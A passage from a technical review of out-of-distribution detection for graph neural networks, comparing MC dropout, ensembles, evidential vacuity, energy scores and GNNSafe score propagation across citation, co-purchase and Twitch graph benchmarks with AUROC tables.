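The alien paper's confidence came entirely from its neighbours, so it varies with the number of edges that are kept. Its predictions now disagree the most of the three papers', and even average confidence ranks the papers correctly.

Results on real graphs are less encouraging. Zhao and colleagues combined dropout with DropEdge and used the scores to find misclassified papers in Cora and CiteSeer. Disagreement reached an AUROC of only 56.1% on Cora and 51.2% on CiteSeer, close to chance, while total entropy reached 76.6% and 71.1%. They report a similar trend for OOD detection but give no figures. Dropping edges can also make the classifier less accurate. Hasanzadeh and colleagues found that a two-layer GCN on Cora was 81.0% accurate with ordinary dropout and 78.4% with DropEdge alone. With four layers, the gap grew to almost five points.

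The dropout rate also affects the scores. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (Verdoja and Kyrki, 2020) analyzes a simple linear network whose output is the sum of $K$ equal weights $w$. If each weight survives with probability $p$, the output has mean $wKp$ and variance $w^2Kp(1-p)$. Fixing the mean at 1 makes the variance $(1-p)/(pK)$. With $p = 0.5$, the variance is 0.063 for 16 units and 0.016 for 64.

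The amount of training data does not appear in the formula, so a larger spread does not necessarily mean that the model has learned less. A threshold set at one dropout rate may also be wrong at another. For models that don't use graphs, *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) reports that dropout uncertainty was unstable when the rate, the training length or the network size changed, and that it consistently had difficulty detecting OOD inputs.

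### Why members can agree on an unfamiliar node

Disagreement is useful only if the members differ on unfamiliar nodes, and message passing reduces that difference. In the same one-layer example, suppose two ensemble members have learned the familiar papers and both give the words in those papers logits of (4, 0). Neither has learned anything about the alien paper's vocabulary, so their logits for its words are arbitrary. The first member gives them (2, 0) and the second gives them (0, 2).

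Without edges, the two members would give topic 1 probabilities of 88% and 12%, and their disagreement would be 0.328. Averaging with three familiar neighbours changes the logits to (3.5, 0) and (3, 0.5) and the probabilities to 97% and 92%, so the disagreement drops to 0.006. The members' predictions still differ for the alien paper's own words, but they agree for its neighbours, which contribute three quarters of the weight. The predictions for the alien paper are therefore confident and unanimous, much like the third row of the table of cases above.

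Vieira and colleagues turn this intuition into a bound. All members fit the labelled nodes, so their predictions nearly coincide there. If each member's predictions also change little from one node to the next, the differences between members cannot grow large close to a labelled node. When the members fit the labels exactly, the bound is

$$\sum_v \mathrm{Var}\left(f(v)\right) \le \frac{\rho - \mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda_U}.$$

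The left side is the variance between members, summed over all nodes. On the right, $\rho$ is an upper bound on the expected roughness of a member's predictions. Roughness, also called Dirichlet energy, is in its simplest version the sum of squared differences between predictions across edges, and it is unrelated to the energy score. $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the least roughness predictions can have while fitting the labels, so the numerator is the roughness left over for disagreement between members.

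The denominator $\lambda_U$ measures how well the edges connect unlabelled nodes to labelled ones. If a graph has a single unlabelled node, $\lambda_U$ is its number of labelled neighbours, so with the same spare roughness, a node with one labelled neighbour can have three times the variance of a node with three. This suggests that disagreement is most likely to reveal unfamiliar nodes that form a cluster far from any label, and least likely to reveal those scattered among labelled nodes. However, the bound assumes that the members' predictions are smooth, and it is only an upper limit, so the members may still agree on remote clusters.

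In experiments on eight graph datasets, Vieira and colleagues found little disagreement between predictions. On classification tasks, it rarely exceeded a tenth of its maximum, $\log C$. An ensemble of five networks raised the likelihood of the correct test labels by less than 1% over a single network, compared with roughly 20% in well-known image studies, and an ensemble of ten gave nearly the same result. Although the networks made nearly the same predictions, they had not converged to the same weights, since averaging their weights generally produced a worse classifier than a single member.

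These experiments did not measure how well disagreement separates OOD nodes from ID nodes, and even tiny disagreements could still rank nodes correctly.

### An early trial with dropout

Zhao and colleagues had already compared the parts of the split as OOD scores in 2020. They used six citation, co-authorship and co-purchase graphs and withheld randomly chosen classes, leaving four of seven in Cora, two of three in PubMed and four of eight in Amazon Photo. They trained in a transductive setting on 20 labelled nodes from each remaining class. For dropout, they ran 100 passes at a rate of 0.5. They scored 1,000 randomly chosen test nodes at a time.

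Their own proposal was an evidential model with a score called vacuity. For each of $K$ classes, the network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k$, which is zero or more, and vacuity is

$$u = \frac{K}{K + \sum_k e_k}.$$

With four classes and no evidence, vacuity is 1. With 36 units of evidence it is 0.1, regardless of how the evidence is divided among the classes. A paper with a lot of evidence for each of two topics therefore has low vacuity, even though its topic is ambiguous.

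Training also pulls each node's evidence towards a target based on its distance from the labelled nodes. Each labelled node contributes evidence for its class to the nodes around it, and the amount falls along a bell curve, from 0.24 at one step to 0.05 at two and 0.004 at three. Nodes far from every label therefore get high vacuity almost by construction. The full model also uses dropout and learns from the predictions of an ordinary GCN, its teacher. The AUROCs, in percent, were as follows.

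| Graph | GCN, entropy | Dropout, total | Dropout, aleatoric | Dropout, disagreement | Vacuity, without distance target | Vacuity, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.7 | 80.9 | 81.9 | 70.5 | 84.5 | 87.6 |
| CiteSeer | 70.8 | 70.6 | 72.3 | 61.4 | 78.6 | 84.8 |
| PubMed | 68.3 | 66.7 | 68.7 | 60.8 | 71.8 | 74.6 |
| Amazon Photo | 84.4 | 84.3 | 84.5 | 58.7 | 64.0 | 93.4 |
| Amazon Computers | 74.0 | 74.3 | 74.4 | 70.5 | 53.7 | 82.3 |
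| Coauthor Physics | 89.1 | 89.3 | 89.2 | 78.4 | 88.7 | 91.3 |

Running a hundred dropout passes barely improved detection over one ordinary prediction. Total entropy scored within 0.3 points of the plain GCN on every graph except PubMed, where it scored 1.6 points lower. The aleatoric part scored better than the plain GCN, but by 1.5 points at most. Disagreement between passes was the worst dropout score on all six graphs, although in theory it should detect OOD nodes best.

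Vacuity's lead depends heavily on the distance target. Removing the target lowered vacuity's result by 29 points on each of the Amazon graphs and left it well below the plain GCN's entropy there. The target suits this test because the withheld classes tend to form clusters with no labels inside them, so distance from the labels is itself a good detector. The target would be less useful for detecting unfamiliar nodes scattered among familiar ones, and it penalises familiar nodes that are far from any label. Vacuity is also not a post-hoc score.

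Zhao and colleagues suggest that the transductive setting explains the weak results for disagreement. Training uses the features of the unlabelled OOD nodes, which could make the network confident about them whatever units dropout removes. They tested this on images, using 50 labelled handwritten digits. When they trained on those alone, average disagreement was higher on pictures of clothing (0.249) than on digits (0.140). They then added 49,950 unlabelled images, half of them clothing, and used three methods that learn from unlabelled data. With all three, disagreement was lower on clothing than on digits (0.049 against 0.116 with one of them).

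The analogy with graphs is imperfect because those three methods include unlabelled images in the training loss and reward consistent or confident predictions on them, while a GCN's loss covers only labelled nodes. Repeating the graph experiment in the inductive setting would be a more direct test. The smoothing that Vieira and colleagues describe is another possible cause, and it would occur in both settings.

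Meneghini and colleagues reproduced the weakness in 2026, when they retrained Zhao's full model with a different choice of withheld classes. Ranking nodes by the model's disagreement did worse than chance on several graphs. On CoraML, disagreement reached an AUROC of 36.8%, compared with 88.5% for total entropy. Replacing a node's features with strong Gaussian noise reversed the result, to 100% for disagreement and 16.9% for total entropy. Such extreme inputs probably make the passes confidently predict different classes, as in the first row of the table of cases.

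### Training runs, passes and memory

Wang and colleagues say that ensembles are less common than other uncertainty methods on graphs mainly because of the computation they require. Dropout and ensembles both need $M$ forward passes for every score, but only an ensemble needs $M$ training runs and $M$ stored sets of weights. Meneghini and colleagues timed both approaches on the same type of graphics processor.

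| Method | Training runs | Passes | Time on CoraML | Time on Coauthor Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GCN | 1 | 1 | about 1 ms | about 12 ms |
| Ensemble of ten GCNs | 10 | 10 | 9 ms | 119 ms |
| Zhao's dropout model, no teacher | 1 | 100 | 80 ms | 620 ms |

The figures for one GCN are a tenth of the ensemble's. The dropout and ensemble rows differ partly because each GCN in the ensemble had four times as many weights as the dropout model on Coauthor Physics. At these speeds, the passes add little time for anyone who scores a graph occasionally. Training an ensemble takes longer than scoring with it, although the runs are independent and can go in parallel.

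Memory use does not have to grow with $M$. The split needs only two running totals for each node, the sum of the members' probabilities and the sum of their entropies, so a program can run the members one at a time and discard each prediction after adding it to the totals. On Coauthor Physics, peak memory with this method was 2.8 GiB for the ensemble and 2.5 GiB for the dropout model. Storing ten sets of weights instead of one adds less than 100 megabytes.

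Zhao's distance target takes extra time to prepare because it requires distances between labelled nodes and all the others. Preparing it took 0.1 seconds on CoraML but about two hours on ogbn-arxiv.

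## The 2023 GNNSafe comparison: softmax against energy, and energy averaged over neighbours

Dropout and ensembles use multiple predictions to improve on a single one. GNNSafe, a detector by Wu and colleagues, uses the graph's edges instead. It computes every node's energy with one ordinary GCN, then averages the energies of connected nodes, a step called score propagation. The 2023 experiments also allow a comparison between MSP and plain energy, since both are baselines.

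### The tests

Each network was a GCN with two layers and 64 hidden units. Wu and colleagues trained each one for 200 passes through the training data and kept the version with the lowest classification loss on validation nodes. Those nodes were all ID, so the choice did not depend on OOD examples.

The GNNSafe paper applied three synthetic shifts to each of Cora, Amazon Photo and Coauthor CS: classes left out of training, changed structure and changed features. The structure shift replaces the edges with ones generated by a stochastic block model and keeps the nodes' features. The feature shift keeps the edges but gives each node a random mixture of two nodes' features.

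Two more tests use shifts that already exist in the data. One splits ogbn-arxiv by publication date. The other uses social networks from the game-streaming site Twitch, with a separate graph for each region. Nodes are users, edges link users who follow each other, and features describe the games they play. The classes are whether or not a user streams mature content. Wu and colleagues trained on the German graph and treated users in the Spanish, French and Russian graphs as OOD.

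### Plain energy is barely better than MSP

The AUROCs below are in percent. The Twitch figures are averages over the three foreign graphs, and the arXiv figures over papers from 2018, 2019 and 2020.

| Test | MSP | Energy | GNNSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, structure | 70.90 | 71.73 | 87.52 |
| Cora, features | 85.39 | 86.15 | 93.44 |
| Cora, left-out classes | 91.36 | 91.40 | 92.80 |
| Amazon Photo, structure | 98.27 | 98.51 | 99.58 |
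| Amazon Photo, features | 97.31 | 97.87 | 98.55 |
| Amazon Photo, left-out classes | 93.97 | 93.81 | 97.35 |
| Coauthor CS, structure | 95.30 | 96.18 | 99.60 |
| Coauthor CS, features | 97.05 | 97.88 | 99.64 |
| Coauthor CS, left-out classes | 94.88 | 95.87 | 97.23 |
| Twitch | 33.59 | 51.24 | 66.82 |
| arXiv | 63.91 | 64.20 | 71.06 |

Energy beat MSP on eight of the nine synthetic tests, but always by less than one point. On arXiv the gap was 0.3 points.

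Even these small differences may come from training rather than from the formulas. MSP and energy are both post-hoc scores, so if they were computed from the same trained network, the classification accuracy listed beside them would match. It differs on ten of the eleven tests. On Cora's structure test, for example, it is 75.5% for MSP and 76.0% for energy. Wu and colleagues therefore seem to have trained a separate network for each score, which could easily change AUROC by half a point.

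The results for FPR95, here the share of OOD nodes accepted, are just as even. Energy had the lower rate on five of the nine synthetic tests. On Coauthor CS with left-out classes, the rate was 18.7% for energy and 23.8% for MSP, but on Cora it was 41.1% for energy and 35.0% for MSP.

Both scores failed on Twitch. MSP's AUROC of 33.59% means the network was usually more confident about foreign users than about German ones. Predictive entropy would have done equally badly, because with only two classes it ranks nodes the same way as MSP. Reversing MSP's ranking would have given 66.41%, almost as good as GNNSafe, but knowing to reverse it would have required labelled OOD examples. Energy's 51.24% is the average of 38.8% on the Spanish graph and about 57% on each of the other two.

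Low classification accuracy may explain part of the difficulty on the two natural shifts. The networks correctly classified only about 70% of familiar Twitch users, with two possible classes, and about 53% of familiar arXiv papers. If a network's predictions are already uncertain for familiar nodes, their uncertainty can increase less for unfamiliar ones.

### How score propagation works

GNNSafe starts from each node's ordinary energy and updates it with the rule

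$$E_i^{\text{new}} = \alpha E_i + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{d_i}\sum_{j \in N(i)} E_j,$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of node $i$'s neighbours and $d_i$ is their number. The constant $\alpha$ is the weight on the node's own energy. Wu and colleagues set it to 0.5 and apply the rule twice.

Suppose a node has an energy of −4 and its three neighbours have energies of −8, −8 and −2. The neighbours' mean is −6, so the node's new energy is 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × (−6) = −5. This lower energy makes the node look more familiar.

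In the second round, the neighbours' energies already include those of their own neighbours. The final score therefore gives a weight of one quarter to the node's original energy, one half to the mean original energy of its neighbours, and one quarter to the average over two-step walks, some of which return to the node. The GCN had already combined features from up to two edges away, so the final score depends on features up to four edges away.

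The rule resembles label propagation, which spreads known labels along edges to unlabelled nodes. Wu and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that connected nodes tend to come from similar distributions, so a node with unfamiliar neighbours is probably unfamiliar too.

Their Proposition 2 describes the direction of each update. If the neighbours' mean energy is below the node's own, the node's energy falls, and if it is above, the energy rises. This follows from rearranging the rule:

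$$E_i^{\text{new}} - E_i = (1-\alpha)\left(\text{neighbours' mean} - E_i\right).$$

The published proof has one inequality sign the wrong way round, but the proposition is correct.

The proposition supports less than Wu and colleagues take it to say, which is that propagation moves a node towards the majority of its neighbours and can help widen the gap between ID and OOD energies. First, the rule uses the mean, which can differ from the majority. If the neighbours' energies were −3, −3 and −12, two of the three would be above the node's −4, but the mean would be −6 and the node's energy would fall to −5. A single extreme energy can dominate the mean in this way, a problem that *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (2025) addresses during training.

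More importantly, the proposition holds for any numbers placed on any graph, so it does not prove that propagation improves detection. A node's neighbours may be a poor guide to whether it is OOD. If an OOD node is surrounded by familiar nodes, propagation lowers its energy towards theirs and makes it harder to detect.

When propagation helps, it may do so by removing noise. Suppose ID energies average −6 and OOD energies average −4, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The AUROC is then 76%. Now give every node four neighbours from its own group, with independent energies, and apply one round of propagation. The averages stay the same, but the standard deviation drops to 1.12, so the groups overlap less and the AUROC rises to 90%. If two of the four neighbours come from the other group instead, the averages move to −5.5 and −4.5, and the AUROC falls to 74%, slightly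 below the original 76%.

Real gains should be smaller than in this example because message passing has already made neighbours' energies similar, leaving less independent noise to remove.

### What propagation gained

In the 2023 results, propagation raised the AUROC on all eleven tests. The largest gain on a synthetic test was on Cora's structure shift, where the AUROC rose from 71.73% to 87.52%. With left-out classes on the same graph, it rose only from 91.40% to 92.80%. On arXiv, it rose from 64.20% to 71.06%, and the increase was largest for the newest papers, at 10.7 points for those from 2020 compared with 4.7 points for those from 2018.

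A detector with these AUROCs can still miss most unfamiliar nodes. On Cora's structure test, FPR95 was 88.7% with plain energy and 73.2% with GNNSafe. On arXiv it was 90.8% and 87.0%, so even after propagation the detector caught only about one newer paper in eight.

Wu and colleagues also replaced the GCN with four other networks on Cora. One was a multilayer perceptron, which classifies each paper from its own words and ignores the edges. GNNSafe performed about as well with the perceptron as with graph networks on one of the three shifts. Averaging the scores over neighbours can therefore provide some of the benefit of a graph, even when the classifier does no message passing.

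Too many rounds of averaging make detection worse. Wu and colleagues varied the number from 1 to 64 on Cora's structure test, and the AUROC first rose and then fell. They suggest that too much averaging makes the scores of different nodes indistinguishable. This explanation seems incomplete, because the ID and OOD nodes in this test are in separate graphs. Repeated averaging draws the scores within a connected graph towards one value, but that value need not be the same for both graphs. The experiment used GNNSafe++, a variant whose training loss includes the propagated energies, so the extra rounds may also have disrupted its training.

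GNNSafe++, which trains on some known OOD nodes, reached AUROCs of 95.36% on Twitch and 74.77% on arXiv, but practitioners may not have such nodes to train on.

### How the benchmark favours averaging

In the feature test, as in the structure test, the OOD nodes make up an entire second graph. Cora's feature test has 2,708 original papers with their edges and 2,708 altered papers with a copy of the same edges (Wang, Qiu and Huang, 2026, *What Information Matters?*). Averaging can therefore only combine a node's score with scores from its own group, which is the favourable case in the calculation above.

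In a working system, a new kind of node would more often join the existing graph and connect to familiar nodes. The left-out-class test is closer to this. On Cora, it has 904 ID papers and 986 OOD papers in one graph, with possible citations between the two groups. Papers mostly cite others on the same topic, so averaging still tends to help, but less.

The results partly fit this explanation. Gains in AUROC points are hard to compare when some scores start near 100%, so a better measure is the share of the gap to 100% that propagation removed.

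| Graph | Structure | Features | Left-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 56% | 53% | 16% |
| Coauthor CS | 90% | 83% | 33% |
| Amazon Photo | 72% | 32% | 57% |

On Cora and Coauthor CS, propagation removed much more of the shortfall when the OOD nodes were in a separate graph. Amazon Photo did not follow this pattern, as propagation helped more with left-out classes than with altered features.

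In the structure test, Cora's random replacement graph is also sparser than the original, with about 2.5 neighbours per node instead of 3.9. In a random graph that sparse, roughly 8% of nodes have no neighbours, and the propagation rule doesn't define a mean for them. A program that used zero as the mean would halve such a node's energy in each round, taking it from −4 to −1 after two rounds and making the node look unfamiliar simply because it had no edges.

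The feature shift may also test ambiguity rather than unfamiliarity. A mixture of two papers' words resembles a paper halfway between two known topics, and a score for aleatoric uncertainty could flag it even if that score can't detect unfamiliar nodes.

Several tests are too easy to distinguish one good detector from another. On Amazon Photo and Coauthor CS, plain MSP scored between 93.97% and 98.27%, and GNNSafe scored above 97% on all six tests. On Amazon's structure test, GNNSafe accepted no OOD nodes at the 95% threshold, so no detector could improve on it by that measure.

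The ODIN baseline also appears to have malfunctioned. ODIN was designed for images and extends MSP by dividing the logits by a temperature and slightly altering the input. With a temperature of 1 and no alteration it is identical to MSP, so a well-tuned version should not do much worse. On Cora, however, ODIN's AUROC was within 0.2 points of 50% for all three shifts and its FPR95 was 100%, which is almost exactly what a detector would score if it gave every node the same value.

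ODIN's Twitch result is also inconsistent. Wu and colleagues list an overall AUROC of 58.16%, but their figures for the Spanish, French and Russian graphs average 67.44%. GNNSafe scores 66.82%, so whether it leads the detectors that train without OOD nodes depends on which ODIN figure is right.

### The same tests in 2025 and 2026

Later papers have reused these tests, but the results they list do not always come from new experiments. *GOLD* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) lists AUROCs on Cora of 82.55% for MSP, 83.09% for energy and 91.25% for GNNSafe. These are the averages of the 2023 results over the three shifts, and the Twitch and arXiv figures are identical to the originals. This agreement is therefore not evidence that the 2023 results can be reproduced.

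Two other papers report new measurements. *Decoupled Graph Energy-based Model for Node Out-of-Distribution Detection on Heterophilic Graphs* (2025) introduces a detector called DeGEM and uses an automatic search to choose settings for it and the baselines. *What Information Matters?* reruns GNNSafe from three random starts but copies the MSP and energy results from earlier papers. The AUROCs from the new runs are as follows.

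| Test | MSP, 2025 | Energy, 2025 | GNNSafe, 2025 | GNNSafe, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, structure | 75.05 | 79.48 | 87.98 | 87.64 |
| Cora, features | 85.87 | 89.34 | 92.18 | 92.76 |
| Cora, left-out classes | 91.10 | 93.26 | 92.36 | 93.19 |
| Amazon Photo, structure | 98.94 | 99.94 | 98.69 | 98.60 |
| Amazon Photo, features | 97.02 | 98.51 | 98.47 | 98.46 |
| Amazon Photo, left-out classes | 95.49 | 97.13 | 97.34 | 96.92 |
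| Twitch | 56.96 | 67.08 | 71.00 | 66.33 |
| arXiv | 64.11 | 66.96 | 71.83 | 70.58 |

GNNSafe's results on Cora, Amazon Photo and arXiv are close to those from 2023, but the gap between MSP and energy changed more. In the tuned 2025 runs, energy led MSP by 1.0 to 4.4 points on the six synthetic tests, a clearer advantage than in 2023. Some of that advantage may come from better training, because the search chose settings for each method separately and the networks again differed in accuracy.

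Propagation also helped less consistently after tuning. In 2023 it helped on every test, but in the 2025 runs it helped on only three of the six synthetic tests. It lowered the AUROC from 93.26% to 92.36% on Cora with left-out classes, but still added nearly five points on arXiv. On three heterophilic graphs in the same study, it lowered the average AUROC from 70.01% to 55.23%.

Results on Twitch vary too much between runs to rank these scores. GNNSafe's average of 66.33% in 2026 is close to the original 66.82%, but the results for each graph changed a lot. The 2023 figures were 49.07% for Spain, 63.49% for France and 87.90% for Russia. Wang and colleagues obtained 70.20%, 49.44% and 79.34% for the same graphs, with standard deviations across the three runs of 18.9, 28.7 and 16.3 points. The same detector can perform well or rank the two groups backwards, depending on the random start. Wu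 and colleagues give one figure per test with no measure of spread.

The 2026 study also covers CiteSeer and PubMed. On CiteSeer, as on Cora, propagation raised energy's AUROC more for structure (65.62% to 79.87%) and features (79.19% to 84.07%) than for left-out classes (89.98% to 90.73%). On PubMed, it added 18 points for structure and 11 for features. Wang and colleagues did not test left-out classes on PubMed because their procedure would have left only one class for training. MSP and plain energy were again close, differing by at most 1.6 points on the two graphs.

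The detectors proposed in all three later papers beat GNNSafe on most of these tests, but none is post-hoc. GOLD trains a generator to imitate the network's internal representations of ID nodes, then trains the classifier to give the imitations higher energy. It reached an AUROC of 99.46% on Twitch but only 73.90% on arXiv. The method in *What Information Matters?* trains the classifier to discard information irrelevant to the class, and still scores nodes by propagated energy. It reached 89.72% on Twitch and 72.72% on arXiv.

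DeGEM did much better on arXiv, averaging 84.44%. It trains a separate energy function by maximum likelihood, a step that ordinary classifier training leaves out, instead of taking its energy from the classifier's logits. It does not propagate the scores afterwards. On Cora with left-out classes, it reached 97.58%, compared with 93.26% for tuned energy from the logits.

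## Tests in which only the graph structure shifts: popularity, locality and density

The structure test in the GNNSafe comparison puts the OOD nodes in a second graph with artificial edges. In *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts*, Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2023) instead leave a real graph unchanged and divide its nodes by position. They compute one number for each node, sort the nodes by it, and treat one half as ID and the other as OOD. They train on 30% of all nodes, drawn at random from the ID half. For the OOD test they use the most shifted 40%, which leaves a gap between the two groups.

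### Three ways to divide a graph

The popularity split uses PageRank. Imagine a walker who follows random edges and, with probability $\alpha$ at each step, jumps to another node instead. PageRank is the share of time the walker spends at each node:

$$\pi = (1-\alpha)\,A D^{-1}\pi + \alpha\, p.$$

Here $D$ holds the number of neighbours of each node, and $p$ gives the probability of landing on each node after a jump, which is the same for every node. The half of the nodes with the highest PageRank is ID. This split imitates a project that labels the most cited papers or the most visited web pages first. The date split of ogbn-arxiv has a similar bias, because older papers have had more time to collect citations.

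For the locality split, the walker always jumps back to the node with the highest PageRank. The nodes it visits most often form a compact region around that node, and these are ID. A web crawler that starts from one page and follows links would collect a similar sample.

The density split uses the local clustering coefficient,

$$c_i = \frac{2\gamma_i}{d_i(d_i-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$ and $\gamma_i$ is the number of edges among those neighbours. Four neighbours make six possible pairs, so if three of the pairs share an edge, the coefficient is 0.5. Nodes with high coefficients are ID. The OOD half is an odd mixture of nodes with a single neighbour, which count as zero, and hubs, whose many neighbours seldom link to one another.

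None of these splits withholds a class, so an OOD node normally has a correct label that the classifier can still predict, and researchers can measure accuracy and detection on the same nodes. But a node's position in the graph is related to its class. On the three graphs that Bazhenov and colleagues examined, the popularity split hardly changed the balance of classes, while the locality split considerably changed the share of some classes. A locality test may therefore partly resemble a test with left-out classes.

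### Entropy, ensembles and evidential models

The comparison covers CoraML, CiteSeer, PubMed, the two Coauthor graphs and the two Amazon graphs. It does not include MSP or energy scores. The simplest detector uses the predictive entropy of a three-layer GCN. The second uses a deep ensemble of such GCNs and scores each node by how much the networks disagree.

The other detectors are evidential. The Graph Posterior Network estimates how common a node's features are within each class and spreads the resulting evidence along the edges. The Natural Posterior Network also estimates densities, but from a GCN's internal representations. In both, low total evidence indicates an unfamiliar node. Bazhenov and colleagues also combined several copies of each model into an ensemble. The AUROCs below, in percent, are averages over the seven graphs, calculated from the published results.

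| Detector | Popularity | Locality | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, entropy | 80.4 | 85.2 | 54.4 |
| GCN ensemble, disagreement | 77.5 | 89.1 | 58.7 |
| Graph Posterior Network | 70.6 | 75.0 | 56.0 |
| Ensemble of the above | 70.6 | 74.8 | 56.6 |
| Natural Posterior Network | 54.1 | 68.9 | 56.6 |
| Ensemble of the above | 50.2 | 63.2 | 57.1 |

Bazhenov and colleagues conclude that simple methods often beat sophisticated ones. This holds for evidential models, since plain entropy beat the Graph Posterior Network on every graph except PubMed in both the popularity and the locality splits.

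Entropy did better than ensemble disagreement on six of seven graphs for popularity, but disagreement did better on six of seven for locality. On CiteSeer's locality split, disagreement reached 98.2%, compared with 89.9% for entropy. The bound by Vieira and colleagues may explain the difference, since it allows ensemble members to disagree more on nodes that are poorly connected to labelled ones. The locality split puts the OOD nodes far from the labels, while the popularity split leaves many of them next to labelled hubs. However, the ensemble results have no measure of spread, and Bazhenov and colleagues do not report the ensemble's total entropy, which might have done as well as its disagreement.

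### Why density is hard to detect

Entropy did little better than chance on the density split, and on some graphs it did worse than chance. Its AUROC was 44.2% on Amazon Computers, 41.1% on Amazon Photo, 37.5% on Coauthor Physics and 36.0% on ogbn-products, a graph of 2.4 million products on which the study tested only entropy.

Bazhenov and colleagues point out that standard graph networks cannot count triangles, which the clustering coefficient depends on. But that limitation alone should give an AUROC near 50%, and the AUROC here is 36%. The hubs in the OOD half are a more likely cause of the reversal. Hubs average over many neighbours, which tends to make their predictions confident, so they look familiar.

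Results with a smaller OOD group give some support for this. When only the 10% of nodes with the lowest coefficients counted as OOD, entropy's AUROC on ogbn-products rose from 36.0% to 68.3%, and the average over all eight graphs rose from 52.1% to 63.2%. The smaller group probably contains fewer hubs, because a hub usually has at least a few edges among its neighbours.

### Does better classification make detection worse?

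Bazhenov and colleagues also looked for ways to keep the classifier accurate on the OOD half. Mixup, which trains on blends of different nodes, often ranked first, ahead of methods designed specifically for shifted data. But it did badly in some cases that its average rank doesn't show. On the popularity split of Amazon Computers, for example, its OOD accuracy was 66.8%, against 83.2% for an ordinary GCN. The two ran in different software frameworks, so training details may account for part of the differences between them.

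They then changed the GCN itself by replacing one of its three graph layers with a layer that processes each node alone, adding connections that skip layers, and replacing the remaining graph layers with GraphSAGE, which keeps a node's own features separate from those of its neighbours. Accuracy on OOD nodes usually rose, but entropy became worse at detecting them on all seven graphs under the popularity shift and on six under the locality shift. Some of the results, in percent, were as follows.

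| Test | OOD accuracy, GCN | OOD accuracy, modified | AUROC, GCN | AUROC, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor CS, popularity | 90.67 | 95.00 | 83.25 | 58.05 |
| PubMed, locality | 81.80 | 87.58 | 66.34 | 54.86 |
| CoraML, popularity | 82.42 | 82.55 | 75.67 | 55.66 |
| Amazon Photo, locality | 64.73 | 57.41 | 93.29 | 83.09 |
| Amazon Computers, density | 85.73 | 86.17 | 44.24 | 59.27 |

Bazhenov and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a trade-off between classifying shifted nodes well and detecting them. A network that classifies shifted nodes well represents them much like familiar ones, so a detector has less information to tell them apart. This must be true in the extreme case, because no score computed from logits can separate an unusual node from a typical one with exactly the same logits.

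The experiment is weaker evidence for a general trade-off. On CoraML, detection lost 20 points while accuracy hardly moved, and on Amazon Photo both got worse. The deep ensemble, on the other hand, often improved both. On CiteSeer's locality split it raised OOD accuracy from 57.0% to 64.7% as well as raising the AUROC. It did the same on four of the other five graphs with usable figures. (The accuracies listed for Coauthor Physics repeat those for Coauthor CS, apparently by mistake.)

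The choice of graph layer may explain much of the loss. The weights that a GCN gives to a node and its neighbours, $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ with self-edges counted, need not add up to 1. Suppose a hub has 99 neighbours, each with no other edges, and every node's own words give logits of (4, 0). An outer node's weights are $1/2$ and $1/\sqrt{200}$, which add up to 0.57, so its logits shrink to (2.3, 0) and its confidence is 91%. The hub's weights add up to 7, and its confidence is almost 100%. If all nodes had equally many neighbours, the weights would add up to 1 and every node's confidence would be 98%.

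Entropy can therefore detect unpopular nodes just because the GCN shrinks their logits. The common form of GraphSAGE takes a plain average over neighbours and does not have this effect. Consistent with this, the modification lowered the average AUROC most on popularity, from 80.4% to 59.2%. The average fell from 85.2% to 73.7% on locality and rose slightly on density. An experiment that changed only the graph layer would show whether this explanation is right, but the study changed three things at once.

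### Whether to flag a node that the classifier gets right

On the locality split of Coauthor CS, the shift barely reduced accuracy, which was 92.3% on ID nodes and 91.2% on OOD nodes. Entropy still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 85.7%. Misclassified OOD nodes alone cannot explain this. Even if all of them ranked above every ID node, the correctly classified OOD nodes would still have to outrank a random ID node at least 84% of the time, so most of the OOD nodes flagged by entropy would have correct predicted labels.

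Whether such a warning is a mistake depends on its purpose. It doesn't help someone looking for new research topics, because a paper far from the labelled ones can still be on a known topic. Someone trying to catch wrong labels would do better to test directly whether the score ranks wrong predictions above right ones. Fuchsgruber and colleagues report that test separately from OOD detection, and their doubts about splitting by PageRank apply here too.

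The case for flagging is stronger if nobody has checked any labels outside the training region, because the user cannot know in advance that the classifier will stay accurate there. On Amazon Photo, the same kind of split reduced accuracy from 93.7% to 64.7%, so a warning would have been well justified. The AUROC there was 93.3%, not very far above the figure for Coauthor CS, so successful detection is a poor guide to how much harm the shift does.

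A low AUROC is also ambiguous. On PubMed's density split it was 58.6%, but accuracy fell by less than a point, so there was little loss of accuracy to detect. On Amazon Computers the low AUROC was a real failure, because accuracy fell from 93.1% to 85.7% while entropy ranked the OOD nodes as more familiar than the in-distribution ones. Meneghini and colleagues make a related objection to using such benchmarks to judge epistemic uncertainty. They argue that a score can separate two groups of nodes well without measuring uncertainty that more data would reduce.

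### Structure and text in the 2025 TextTopoOOD tests

*Text Meets Topology* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested MSP, energy and GNNSafe's propagated energy on a benchmark called TextTopoOOD. The benchmark covers 11 networks in which each node has a text, such as a paper's abstract or a product review, that a language model turns into 384 numbers. All three scores use the same classifier settings and have identical classification accuracy, so differences in training are much less of a concern than in the 2023 GNNSafe results.

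The structural tests rewire the edges at random with a stochastic block model, or reconnect nodes by text similarity. Another test swaps texts between nodes and keeps the edges. The textual tests replace words with synonyms or antonyms and add a spelling error to each replaced word, so they test sensitivity to typos as well as to vocabulary. As in the 2023 structure and feature tests, the OOD nodes are in an altered copy of the whole graph. These are some of the AUROCs, in percent.

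| Graph and shift | MSP | Energy | Propagated energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, mild rewiring | 66.22 | 74.01 | 81.45 |
| Cora, synonyms | 76.01 | 85.44 | 91.46 |
| Cora, texts swapped between classes | 81.18 | 90.50 | 96.20 |
| Cora, texts swapped within a class | 49.48 | 54.24 | 56.71 |
| PubMed, mild rewiring | 61.99 | 62.91 | 74.60 |
| PubMed, synonyms | 76.59 | 82.78 | 90.22 |
| ogbn-arxiv, mild rewiring | 88.80 | 95.61 | 9.88 |
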